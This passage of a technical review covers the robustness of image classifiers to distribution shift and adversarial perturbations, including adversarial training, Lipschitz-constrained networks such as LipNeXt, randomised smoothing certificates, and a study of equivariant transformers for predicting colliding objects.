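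Another possible constraint is a fixed first stage modelled on the visual cortex. Cells in the brain's first visual area respond to edges of particular sizes and angles, and a designer can imitate them with filters that training cannot change. If the weights of each filter sum to zero, brightening every pixel by the same amount does not change the output. Noise still does, because independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each pixel gives a filter $\kappa$ an output noise of variance $\sigma^2\sum_u \kappa(u)^2$, which is zero only if all the filter's weights are zero. Wider, smoother filters reduce the noise relative to large shapes, but they also remove fine detail from clean images. Fixing the filters leaves fewer weights to learn, but the network still has to apply them to every image.

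Removing weights from a network is a cruder constraint, and its effect depends on the type of corruption. *Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022) studied CIFAR-10 networks with 50–95% of their weights removed. One family of methods, which selects a small network from the randomly initialised weights of a larger one, improved robustness to fine-grained corruptions such as noise. For these corruptions, a network with higher accuracy on clean images could have lower accuracy on corrupted ones. For broad changes such as brightness, accuracy on clean images was often a good predictor of accuracy on corrupted ones. No single property measured in the study consistently explained robustness.

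### More images or a wider range of images

Adding augmented images changes both the number of training images and the range they cover. In *Control+Shift*, Friedman and Chowers (2024) separated the two by using an image generator, which turns a list of random numbers, called a code, into a picture. They trained classifiers on pictures from one hemisphere of the space of codes and tested them on pictures from hemispheres rotated by various angles. The pictures resembled CIFAR-10 or ImageNet photographs and looked much the same to people at every angle, but the classifiers' accuracy fell steadily as the angle increased.

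Doubling the number of training pictures from the same hemisphere barely changed this drop for ResNet20, a small convolutional network. Training on pictures from the whole space eliminated it, as expected, because the test pictures then came from within the training range. The first result is more informative, and agrees with Wang's finding that extra data did not make up for missing rotations.

Friedman and Chowers define a shift's intensity as the share of the test range that lies outside the training range, which understates how large the shifts were. Turning a hemisphere by 30° gives an intensity of only one sixth. But the codes for the CIFAR-like pictures have 3,072 dimensions, so the sampling method places nearly all the training codes about 45° from the hemisphere's axis. After the turn, nearly all the test codes are about 52° from the old axis. Almost every test picture therefore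 came from a region that the training pictures barely covered, even though the two hemispheres mostly overlap.

Friedman and Chowers also compared models with weaker and stronger built-in assumptions. The model with the weakest assumptions was a support vector machine that compares images by overall similarity. The others were MLP-Mixer, which applies fully connected layers across image patches, a vision transformer and ResNet20. Models with stronger assumptions suited to images lost less accuracy under the shifts. Standard random augmentation made every model more robust, but accuracy still fell by around 10%.

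These results come from training sets of only 50,000 images, and training sets that small favour models with strong built-in assumptions. In Gunasekar's experiments with the same number of images, advanced augmentation helped a vision transformer perform almost as well as convolutional networks.

### Do the older rankings still hold?

ImageNet-C is a weaker test for models trained on billions of images from the web, because that data already contains blurred, noisy and heavily compressed photographs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six artificial distortions for *LAION-C* that should be rare even in web data. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other photographs, another redraws it in short vertical lines, and a third covers it with small stickers. As in ImageNet-C, each distortion has five intensities. The models classified the images into 16 categories, and 19 people did the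 same task in a laboratory.

| Model or observer | ImageNet accuracy | LAION-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-G, a large vision transformer | 89.8% | 67.5% |
| ViT-H, a vision transformer trained on web images | 88.6% | 57.3% |
| ConvNeXt-XXL, a convolutional network trained on web images | 88.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | – | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | 50.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 81.2% | 19.9% |
| Best person | – | 55.2% |
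| Average person | – | 47.0% |

The older rankings only partly hold. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, which means that two models picked at random come in the same order on both about 83% of the time. Li and colleagues compared finished models, so their results do not show whether AugMix would still be better than anti-aliasing. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are also well behind current models.

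Convolution seems to matter much less at this scale than in Friedman and Chowers's experiments. The convolutional ConvNeXt-XXL and the transformer ViT-H had the same clean accuracy, and the transformer scored only 2.5 points higher on LAION-C. Both did far better than ResNet-50, which is much smaller and was trained only on ImageNet.

The best models also outperformed the best person on average, the opposite of what Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018. But at the highest intensity, stickers hide about 92% of the object, so the models may not be recognising it. Li and colleagues suspect that the models rely on what remains of the background.

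Training on the test distortions is still very effective. After Li and colleagues trained ViT-H further on distorted images, its accuracy on the vertical-line pictures rose from 51.2% to 93.6%, and at the highest intensity from 19.4% to 90.0%. Its accuracy on undistorted images fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. They did this to check that the distorted pictures still contained enough information to be classified, and they advise against it for making models robust to unanticipated distortions.

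## Image classifiers under worst-case perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, often invisible to a person, that someone has chosen to make a predictor wrong. An attacker who tailors perturbations to one network can fool it with changes much smaller than the noise, blur and fog in ImageNet-C. Inputs altered in this way almost never arise by chance, so good accuracy under random noise is weak evidence of good accuracy on them.

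Most of the guarantees below measure a perturbation $\delta$ by its Euclidean length, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a perturbation of length 1 could change one pixel by 255 units on the usual scale, or 100 pixels by 25 units each. Other work limits the largest change to any single pixel value rather than the perturbation's length, so the two kinds of results are not directly comparable.

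A classifier's robust accuracy at radius $\epsilon$ is the share of test images that it labels correctly under every perturbation of length up to $\epsilon$. For a large network, nobody can check every perturbation. Running an attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because the attack may miss some failures. Certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certificate of radius at least $\epsilon$, gives a lower bound.

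Certificates, unlike complete insensitivity to noise, allow a classifier to give different images different labels, because the certified radius is very small for an image close to a decision boundary.

### Training on the worst inputs an attack can find

Adversarial training is augmentation with the most damaging inputs that an attack can find. Ordinary augmentation minimises the average loss over random transformations. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replace that average with a maximum over a set $S$ of allowed perturbations. For $m$ training examples, the objective is

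$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{\delta\in S}\, \ell(w;\, x_i+\delta,\, y_i).$$

The attacker chooses the perturbation that maximises the loss, and the developer chooses the weights that minimise that maximum. Mądry and colleagues approximate the maximum with projected gradient descent, which starts from a random point near the image and repeatedly changes each pixel a little in the direction that increases the loss. Whenever a step leaves the allowed set, the method moves back to the nearest point inside. Training then updates the weights on the final image.

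Each search step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with ten search steps per update takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. The network also needs to be larger, because a boundary that stays some distance from every training image can be much more complicated than one that only separates the classes. Mądry and colleagues achieved over 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried.

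The search finds an allowed perturbation whose loss is at most the true maximum, so a low loss may mean that the network is robust on that training image or that the search failed. For example, if the loss is flat around an image and rises steeply in one small region, the gradient gives the search no direction to follow. A low loss would prove that no allowed perturbation causes a misclassification only if the search had found the true maximum. Even then, the proof would cover only the training images, not the new images that the network classifies in use.

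Mądry and colleagues tested how reliable their search was by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations with very similar losses. They conclude that much worse perturbations are hard to find with gradients, but accept that isolated ones might exist.

Measured robustness can change with the attack, as a more recent example shows. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests classifiers with a standard collection of attacks. The paper that introduced it, *RobustBench*, invites outsiders to submit attacks tailored to particular models, since the standard collection can overestimate robustness. One CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard scored 75.28% against the standard attacks but 73.10% against a tailored one, and a better attack might lower the figure again.

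### From a Lipschitz constant to a certificate

A certificate needs a limit on how fast the network's outputs can change. Let $F(x)$ be the list of scores that a classifier gives to the classes. It has Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$\lVert F(x)-F(x')\rVert_2 \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert_2 \quad\text{for all } x \text{ and } x'.$$

Suppose the classifier gives class $y$ the highest score, and let $d = F(x+\delta)-F(x)$ be the change in the scores after a perturbation. Its length is at most $L\lVert\delta\rVert_2$. For a rival class $j$, the gap between the scores changes by $d_y-d_j$. The most damaging change lowers the top score and raises the rival's by equal amounts, which gives

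$$|d_y-d_j| \le \sqrt2\,\sqrt{d_y^2+d_j^2} \le \sqrt2\,L\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2 .$$

The prediction cannot change while this is less than the original gap. The closest rival is the first that could overtake, so the certified radius is

$$R(x) = \frac{F_y(x)-\max_{j\ne y}F_j(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

For example, suppose a network with $L=1$ gives a photograph scores of 2.1 for "cat", 1.4 for "dog" and less for everything else. The margin between the top two scores is 0.7, so the radius is $0.7/1.414 \approx 0.49$. No perturbation shorter than this can change the prediction. If $L$ were 100, the same scores would give a radius of only 0.005.

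A large margin is weak evidence of robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on Lipschitz-constrained networks, compares two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of about 0.07 is enough to reduce it to zero, so the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least 100. A network with a constant of 1 has a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image.

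Like exact invariance, a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Certified robust accuracy therefore counts a prediction only if it is certified and matches the correct label, which is known for test images but not for images the classifier receives in deployment.

The certified changes are also very small. An ImageNet photograph at the usual resolution of 224 × 224 has 150,528 colour values. Brightening all of them by one unit out of 255 moves the photograph a distance of $\sqrt{150{,}528}/255 \approx 1.5$, which is outside a radius of 1. Certificates at these radii therefore offer little protection against fog, blur or a rotated camera.

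### Why orthogonal layers tighten the bound

Every network built from standard layers other than attention has a finite Lipschitz constant, but it is hard to find an upper bound on that constant that is small enough to be useful. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid bound for the whole network, but usually a very loose one.

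For example, one layer might double feature $a$ and halve feature $b$, and the next might halve $a$ and double $b$. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the product is 4. But together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With ten such pairs, the product is $4^{10}$, or about a million, and the certificate is a million times too small. The product equals the true constant only if the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most, which is rarely the case.

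An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, so a stack of orthogonal layers has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 and the product bound is tight. Orthogonality also keeps differences between images from fading as they pass through the network. If the layers instead shrink some directions and stretch none, the constant is still at most 1, but those differences can fade. The scores then end up close together, and the certificates are valid but tiny.

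The steps between linear layers matter for the same reason. The common ReLU function replaces negative values with zero, which erases the differences between them. Lipschitz networks often sort values or take absolute values instead.

Adding a penalty to the loss is a simple way to keep the matrices orthogonal, but the result is only approximate. A network can instead compute exactly orthogonal matrices from unrestricted parameters, though this adds computation to every training step. The optimiser can also move directly from one orthogonal matrix to another.

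A limit on $L$ alone rules out few classifiers, because dividing all of a network's scores by its constant gives a network with a constant of 1 and the same predictions. But the limit makes the margins reflect real distances, so developers can train for large margins. They typically penalise any training image whose margin is below $\sqrt2\,L\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the radius they want to certify.

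Orthogonal layers are more restrictive. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that certain ReLU networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate every single-output function with that constant. They know of no such result for functions with several outputs, which a classifier with many classes needs. In practice, both the architecture and the demand for large margins tend to lower accuracy on unaltered images.

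### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing gives robustness certificates without restricting the architecture. The developer trains an ordinary classifier $f$ on images with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. At test time, $f$ classifies many noisy copies of each image, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common class. The method combines augmentation with test-time averaging, using noise in place of rotations.

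Let $p_A$ be the probability that $f$ chooses the most common class under this noise, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed prediction cannot change within a radius of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. In practice they replace $p_B$ with $1-p_A$, the most it could be, which simplifies the radius to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma=0.5$ and 99% of the votes, this is $0.5\times2.33\approx1.16$.

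The proof for two classes asks which classifier would be easiest to fool, given only that it chooses the top class with probability $p_A$. The answer is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. Moving the image by $\delta$ then moves the whole cloud of noisy copies $\lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma$ standard deviations towards the boundary, so the top class's share of the votes falls to

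$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

This stays above one half as long as $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. No other classifier consistent with $p_A$ does worse, so the result holds for every $f$. The bound is the best possible if only $p_A$ and $p_B$ are known about $f$.

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image and calculated a lower limit for $p_A$ that is wrong with a probability of at most 0.1%. The expected number of wrong certificates over 10,000 test images is therefore at most ten. Certifying an image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, using a graphics card of the time. The number of copies also limits the certified radius, which cannot exceed about $3.8\sigma$ even if the classifier gives all 100,000 copies the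 same label.

A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier declined to answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close.

More noise makes larger certified radii possible but obscures more of the image. With $\sigma=0.5$, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier had an accuracy of 57% on unaltered images and a certified accuracy of 37% at radius 1. With $\sigma=1$, accuracy on unaltered images was 44% and certified accuracy at radius 3 was 12%.

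The theorem relies on the voting and holds however $f$ was trained, but without noise augmentation during training the votes are usually too scattered to certify anything. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, measured this on CIFAR-10 with $\sigma=0.5$. The smoothed classifier gave the right answer with a certificate of any size on 63.4% of images with this augmentation and 8.4% without it.

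Smoothing is itself a Lipschitz constraint, because averaging over noise prevents the probability of a class from changing abruptly between nearby images. If $p_c(x)$ is the probability that $f$ assigns a noisy copy of $x$ to class $c$, then $\Phi^{-1}(p_c(x))$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$, however abruptly $f$ changes. Brau and colleagues explain that the radius formula follows from this bound. The difference between two such functions has a Lipschitz constant of at most $2/\sigma$, and dividing the gap between the top two classes' values of $\Phi^{-1}(p_c(x))$ by $2/\sigma$ gives $R$. The factor is 2 rather than $\sqrt2$ because the bound applies to each class separately, and both values could change by the full amount at once.

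An orthogonal network gets its Lipschitz constant from its weights and computes exact scores in a single run, whereas randomised smoothing gets the constant from the noise and has to estimate the scores by sampling.

### LipNeXt

Lipschitz networks were small until recently, mostly with 32 million parameters or fewer, and did badly on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to between one and two billion parameters.

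The main obstacle was spatial processing. An ordinary convolution changes the lengths of its inputs, and making it orthogonal is expensive. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single feature map preserves all distances only if its filter has one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Apart from a possible change of sign, such a convolution just shifts the map. LipNeXt therefore uses shifts directly. Each block works as follows:

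1. Add a learned value for each position, so that the network can tell where things are.
2. Mix the features at each position with an orthogonal matrix.
3. Move a sixteenth of the features one place in each of the four directions, with wrap-around at the edges, and leave the other three quarters where they are.
4. Mix the features again with orthogonal matrices.
5. Take the absolute value of three quarters of the features.

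None of these steps can increase the distance between two images, and only the absolute values can reduce it. The shifts have no parameters, but without them accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting all the features also lowered accuracy, to 79.0%, perhaps because the network then loses information about where they came from.

During training, the optimiser multiplies each orthogonal matrix by one close to the identity. It approximates this small rotation with a few matrix multiplications and corrects the accumulated error after each pass through the data. Constrained training is therefore no longer especially slow. On eight H100 graphics cards, the one-billion-parameter model took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet, an earlier Lipschitz network with 86 million parameters.

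The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and certified robust accuracy at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small images, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200. Some of the models also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

| Dataset | Parameters | Generated images | Unaltered | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
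| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | no | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | yes | 62.1% | 51.2% | 38.5% | 27.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | yes | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | no | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

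On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate models for radius 0.14 and radius 1. With two billion parameters, the model for radius 0.14 classified 57.0% of unaltered images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 41.2%. For radius 1, the figures were 41.0% and 22.4%. The best earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison had a certified accuracy of 14.2% at radius 1.

Larger models did better, but the gains were small relative to the increase in size. In tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes, going from about 64 million to one billion parameters raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On the full dataset, BRONet came close to LipNeXt at radius 0.14 with less than a twentieth of the parameters, reaching 40.7% after training on generated images.

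The guarantee also assumes exact arithmetic. LipNeXt trains in a low-precision number format, so its matrices are only approximately orthogonal. If each of 32 blocks lengthened distances by 0.4%, the whole network's Lipschitz constant could reach 1.14 instead of 1, and its certificates would be up to 14% too large. Brau and colleagues describe a worse case in the published code for an earlier Lipschitz network. The code certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at radius 1.58, although attacks found many adversarial examples within that distance. A common source of error is an iterative method for estimating a layer's largest singular value. It approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes $L$ too small and the certificate too large.

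### Do generated images help a constrained network?

The generated images in the table augment the training data with new pictures from another model instead of altered copies of existing ones. For the CIFAR-10 network with 256 million parameters, they raised accuracy on unaltered images by 3.2 points and certified accuracy by 6.0, 9.2 and 11.6 points at the three radii. On CIFAR-100, the gains were between 4.7 and 7.1 points.

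Training on generated images also made larger networks worthwhile. Without them, increasing the CIFAR-10 network from 64 to 256 million parameters reduced certified accuracy at radius 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which large margins on the training images do not carry over to new ones. With generated images, increasing the network from 256 to 512 million parameters raised certified accuracy at every radius.

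Other Lipschitz networks also benefit; for example, BRONet's certified accuracy on ImageNet rose from 37.6% to 40.7%. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy, so further gains require ever larger datasets.

The architectural constraint makes each certificate valid, even for a network with random weights, while the extra data determine how many images receive a useful certificate.

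### How LipNeXt compares with smoothing

Lin and colleagues also measured standard randomised smoothing with noisy training, at radii close to those used for LipNeXt. Certified accuracy can only fall as the radius grows, so measurements at a smaller and a larger radius bound the accuracy at any radius between them. LipNeXt's figures are for the largest models trained without generated images.

| Dataset and radius | LipNeXt | Smoothing, $\sigma=0.5$ |
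|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.14 | 73.2% | 51.8–58.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.28 | 58.8% | 41.4–51.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.42 | 43.3% | 41.4–51.8% |
| ImageNet, 0.14 | 41.2% | 52.7–55.4% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 22.4% | 34.6% |

LipNeXt is better at small radii on CIFAR-10, but smoothing is clearly ahead on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 comparison is somewhat unfair to smoothing, because $\sigma=0.5$ suits larger radii and less noise would certify more images at small ones. Smoothing can also exceed the figures in the table. An ensemble of networks reached 39.6% on ImageNet at radius 1 in the same tests, and Hu and colleagues note that removing the noise with a diffusion model before classification improves smoothing further.

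Smoothing probably has the advantage on ImageNet because it can use any architecture, including those that already work well there. Its drawbacks are a small chance of a wrong certificate and the amount of computation it needs. LipNeXt needs one run per image, whereas Cohen and colleagues used 100,000, though each run of a two-billion-parameter network also takes a lot of computation.

The difference in speed matters even more for segmentation. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, built a Lipschitz network that labels every pixel of a street scene. It certifies a 1,024 × 1,024 image in under 0.1 seconds, about 600 times faster than smoothing with comparable certificates.

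Their method accounts for the attacker having to change all the pixels' labels with a single perturbation. If pixel $i$ has a certified radius $R_i$, an attack of length $\epsilon$ can change the labels of a group of pixels only if $\sum_i R_i^2 \le \epsilon^2$ over that group. Adding up $R_i^2$ from the least robust pixel to the most, and stopping before the total exceeds $\epsilon^2$, gives the largest number of labels that could change. If every radius were 0.1, an attack of length 1 could change at most 100 of the million or so labels.

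### How it compares with adversarial training

According to RobustBench, the best adversarially trained model for CIFAR-10 correctly classifies 93.68% of unaltered images and 73.71% of attacked ones. LipNeXt correctly classifies 92.7% of unaltered images, but its certified accuracy at radius 0.42 is 55.8%. On CIFAR-100, the leading model on RobustBench correctly classifies 75.22% of unaltered images and 42.66% of attacked ones, while LipNeXt correctly classifies 63.6% of unaltered images and has a certified accuracy of 28.3%.

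The robustness figures measure robustness to different perturbations. The leaderboard's attacks can change every colour value by up to 8 units out of 255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, so these perturbations can have a Euclidean length of up to $8\sqrt{3072}/255 \approx 1.74$. LipNeXt's certificate at radius 0.42 guarantees protection against a change of only about 2 units to every value. However, it also covers a change of 100 units to a single value, which the leaderboard's attacks are not allowed to make.

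The adversarially trained models also face an easier test, since their scores count every image on which the known attacks failed. Even so, they resist much larger changes across the whole image, and the gap is too wide for imperfect attacks alone to explain. A developer who needs the best performance against known attacks would probably choose adversarial training, but it cannot prove on its own that a model is robust.

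Adversarial training at this level also takes a very large amount of computation. Brau and colleagues report that the leading CIFAR-10 model used 300 million generated images and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Its developers fitted a trend that suggests robust accuracy would level off at around 90%, and that reaching this would take about $10^{30}$ operations.

### A faster version of smoothing that loses the guarantee

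Lin and colleagues propose a way to make smoothing much faster and to avoid noisy training altogether. Their method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, replaces the votes of the real network with those of a simple statistical model:

1. Approximate the network near the image by a linear function, so that Gaussian noise in the pixels produces roughly Gaussian noise in the scores.
2. Replace the resulting distribution of class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard one that is cheap to sample.
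3. Draw 100,000 samples from it, count how often the top class wins, and calculate a lower limit for $p_A$ as in ordinary smoothing.
4. Insert this limit into the formula $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

On CIFAR-10, this takes 0.7 seconds per image instead of 9.8. Lin and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 75.2% at radius 1, compared with 21.8% for ordinary smoothing with noisy training. They say the method preserves the formal guarantee.

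Cohen and colleagues' theorem requires a lower limit on how often the real network chooses the top class under noise, and step 3 does not provide one. Its limit allows only for chance in sampling the substitute, so it would be just as narrow if the substitute were completely wrong. Lin and colleagues prove a bound on the error of step 2 when the noise in the scores is small, but they don't use this bound to calculate the radius, and it doesn't cover the error from step 1. The linear approximation also assumes small noise, but with $\sigma=0.5$, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about 28.

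Their own results show that the approximation fails. For networks trained without noise, the new method predicts correctly and puts $p_A$ above one half for 85.4% of CIFAR-10 images. Sampling the real network 100,000 times per image confirms this for only 8.4%. With so many samples, random error is far too small to explain the difference, so the supposed lower limit must be wrong for most images. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures are 67.0% and 0.4%. These radii are therefore not certificates, though they might still be useful as rough estimates of robustness.

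Sampling the real network more efficiently can speed up smoothing without this problem. In the same tests, a method by Voracek that updates its confidence limits as the votes arrive cut the time on CIFAR-10 from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds, with almost the same certified accuracy.

Estimated Lipschitz constants can invalidate a guarantee in the same way. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for protecting existing classifiers, for which valid global bounds are too large to be useful. The method estimates a constant near each image and rejects images whose margins are suspiciously small. Because an estimate can be too low, a rejection counts as certified only if the estimate passes a separate check for that image. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the method rejected every adversarial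 example tested, but only 62–82% of those rejections were certified.

For attacks of length 0.5, one version of the detector also rejected 93.6% of unaltered images. After adversarial training of the underlying network, that share fell to 32.2%, while the detector still caught at least 99% of the attacks.

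## Predicting the motion of colliding objects

It is hard to say which approach is more efficient unless both get the same amount of computation, and few experiments ensure this. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) did so for a plain transformer and an equivariant one, both trained to predict how colliding objects move. They fixed the computation and varied the amount of data in one experiment, and varied the computation with plenty of data in the other.

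### The task and the two networks

In each simulation, 3 to 10 rigid objects fall, collide and land on a floor. The setup recreates MOVi-B, a benchmark that *Learning rigid dynamics with face interaction graph networks* (2022) used to test a specialised simulator. Each object's surface is a mesh of triangular faces, and a scene has 5,470 faces on average. Brehmer and colleagues generated 400,000 training trajectories, each with 96 frames at 48 frames per second. The network receives two consecutive frames and predicts the position of every corner of the mesh in the next frame. The loss is the mean squared error of these positions.

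Rotating a whole scene, including the direction of gravity, rotates the objects' motion with it. Shifting or reflecting the scene likewise shifts or reflects the motion, so the correct predictions are exactly equivariant to all three.

Both networks treat each face as a token, the basic unit of a transformer's input, and use attention to combine information from different faces. The equivariant network is the Geometric Algebra Transformer, from the paper of the same name by Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues (2023). It stores geometric information in multivectors, sets of 16 numbers that can represent a point, line, plane, shift or rotation. When the scene rotates, these numbers change by a fixed rule, and each layer's outputs must change by the same rule. An unrestricted linear map from one multivector to another has 16 × 16 = 256 free coefficients, but an equivariant one has only nine. Equivariant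 linear maps can't construct new quantities like the shift between two points, so the network also multiplies multivectors together. It needs the direction of gravity as an input because its architecture treats all directions the same.

The plain transformer also has constraints. Both networks ignore the order of the faces, and both keep objects rigid by predicting a shift and rotation for each face, averaging these over each object and moving the whole object by the average. Enforcing rigidity improved accuracy substantially in early tests. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding a third constraint.

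### Ten times as many operations per parameter

In an ordinary layer, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. Computing the gradients takes about twice as much arithmetic again, so training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. For a network with $N$ parameters that processes $D$ tokens, counting repeats, the total is

$$C = \xi N D,$$

where $\xi$ is 6 for the plain transformer and about 61.2 for the equivariant one.

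The equivariant network's figure of 61 operations per parameter is higher because each coefficient acts on several of a multivector's 16 numbers. Software usually applies the nine coefficients as a full 16 × 16 matrix, which takes 256 multiplications, although only 24 of the entries can be nonzero. The network's ordinary channels lower the average. A rough count from the published layer sizes gives about 51 operations per parameter when multiplications by zero are included and 9 when they are excluded, so the figure of 61 probably includes many of them.

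With the same computation budget and number of tokens, the equivariant network can have only about a tenth as many parameters as the plain transformer. For $10^{18}$ operations and 200 billion tokens, the transformer can have about 830,000 parameters and the equivariant network about 82,000. If both had the same number of parameters, the equivariant network would use ten times as much computation.

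### Varying the amount of data

In the data experiment, every network trained with $10^{18}$ operations. Brehmer and colleagues varied the number of different tokens from 2 million, which is fewer than 400 scenes, to 200 billion, which is the whole dataset. With the smallest set, the token counts imply about 100,000 passes through the same scenes. (The paper gives 600,000, which is closer to the number of weight updates.)

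They also trained the plain transformer with augmentation, shifting each scene horizontally and rotating it about the vertical axis by new random amounts on every pass. They didn't tilt the scenes, because the plain transformer isn't given the direction of gravity and couldn't have predicted which way the objects would fall.

Without augmentation, the equivariant network outperformed the transformer at every dataset size, and its lead grew substantially as the data became scarcer. Augmentation closed this gap when the networks made thousands of passes through a small dataset, even though both networks were limited to the same number of operations. But when the networks saw each scene only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant network stayed ahead.

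### Varying the amount of computation

In the compute experiment, Brehmer and colleagues used budgets from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ operations and tried several network sizes at each. They then fitted the test loss $L$ as the sum of one term that shrinks with network size and another that shrinks with training length:

$$L_{\mathrm{plain}} = \frac{1.27}{N^{0.909}} + \frac{0.202}{D^{0.379}}, \qquad L_{\mathrm{equiv}} = \frac{0.000282}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{469}{D^{0.734}}.$$

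For a fixed budget, a larger network has to train on fewer tokens. Choosing the split that gives the lowest loss leads to

$$L^*_{\mathrm{plain}} = \frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}}, \qquad L^*_{\mathrm{equiv}} = \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}.$$

The powers of $C$ are scaling exponents, which describe how fast the loss falls as computation grows. The equivariant network had a lower loss at every budget, but the exponents' 95% intervals, 0.213–0.284 and 0.212–0.267, overlap almost entirely, so there is no good evidence that its loss falls at a different rate. This may depend on the task. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) found different exponents for different architectures when predicting atomic forces.

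The table shows what the fits imply at each budget. The last column gives how many times as much computation the plain transformer would need to match the equivariant one.

| Operations | Plain: parameters | Plain: tokens | Equivariant: parameters | Equivariant: tokens | Ratio of losses | Computation to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{16}$ | 250,000 | 6.7 billion | 3,900 | 42 billion | 2.3 | 21× |
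| $10^{17}$ | 490,000 | 34 billion | 19,000 | 88 billion | 2.1 | 16× |
| $10^{18}$ | 960,000 | 170 billion | 89,000 | 180 billion | 2.0 | 12× |
| $10^{19}$ | 1.9 million | 880 billion | 420,000 | 380 billion | 1.8 | 9× |

The loss is a squared distance, so halving it reduces the typical error in position by only about 30%. But loss falls so slowly with added computation that the plain transformer would need roughly ten times as much training to achieve even this improvement.

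The best way to use extra computation also differs between the two networks. With ten times the computation, the best plain transformer is about twice as large and trains on five times as many tokens, while the best equivariant network is nearly five times as large and trains on twice as many. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that a tiny equivariant network already does well because a few multivectors are enough to represent free fall, whereas detecting collisions takes a larger network. They also mention less interesting explanations, such as different initialisation or ratios of width to depth.

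Extrapolating from these fits would be risky. Taken literally, the two loss curves cross at about $10^{27}$ operations, but a small change in either exponent would move that point by many orders of magnitude or remove it. The fit also predicts too low a loss for the largest equivariant networks. At $10^{19}$ operations, the best plain transformer makes more than four passes through the dataset, so augmentation might have helped it a little.

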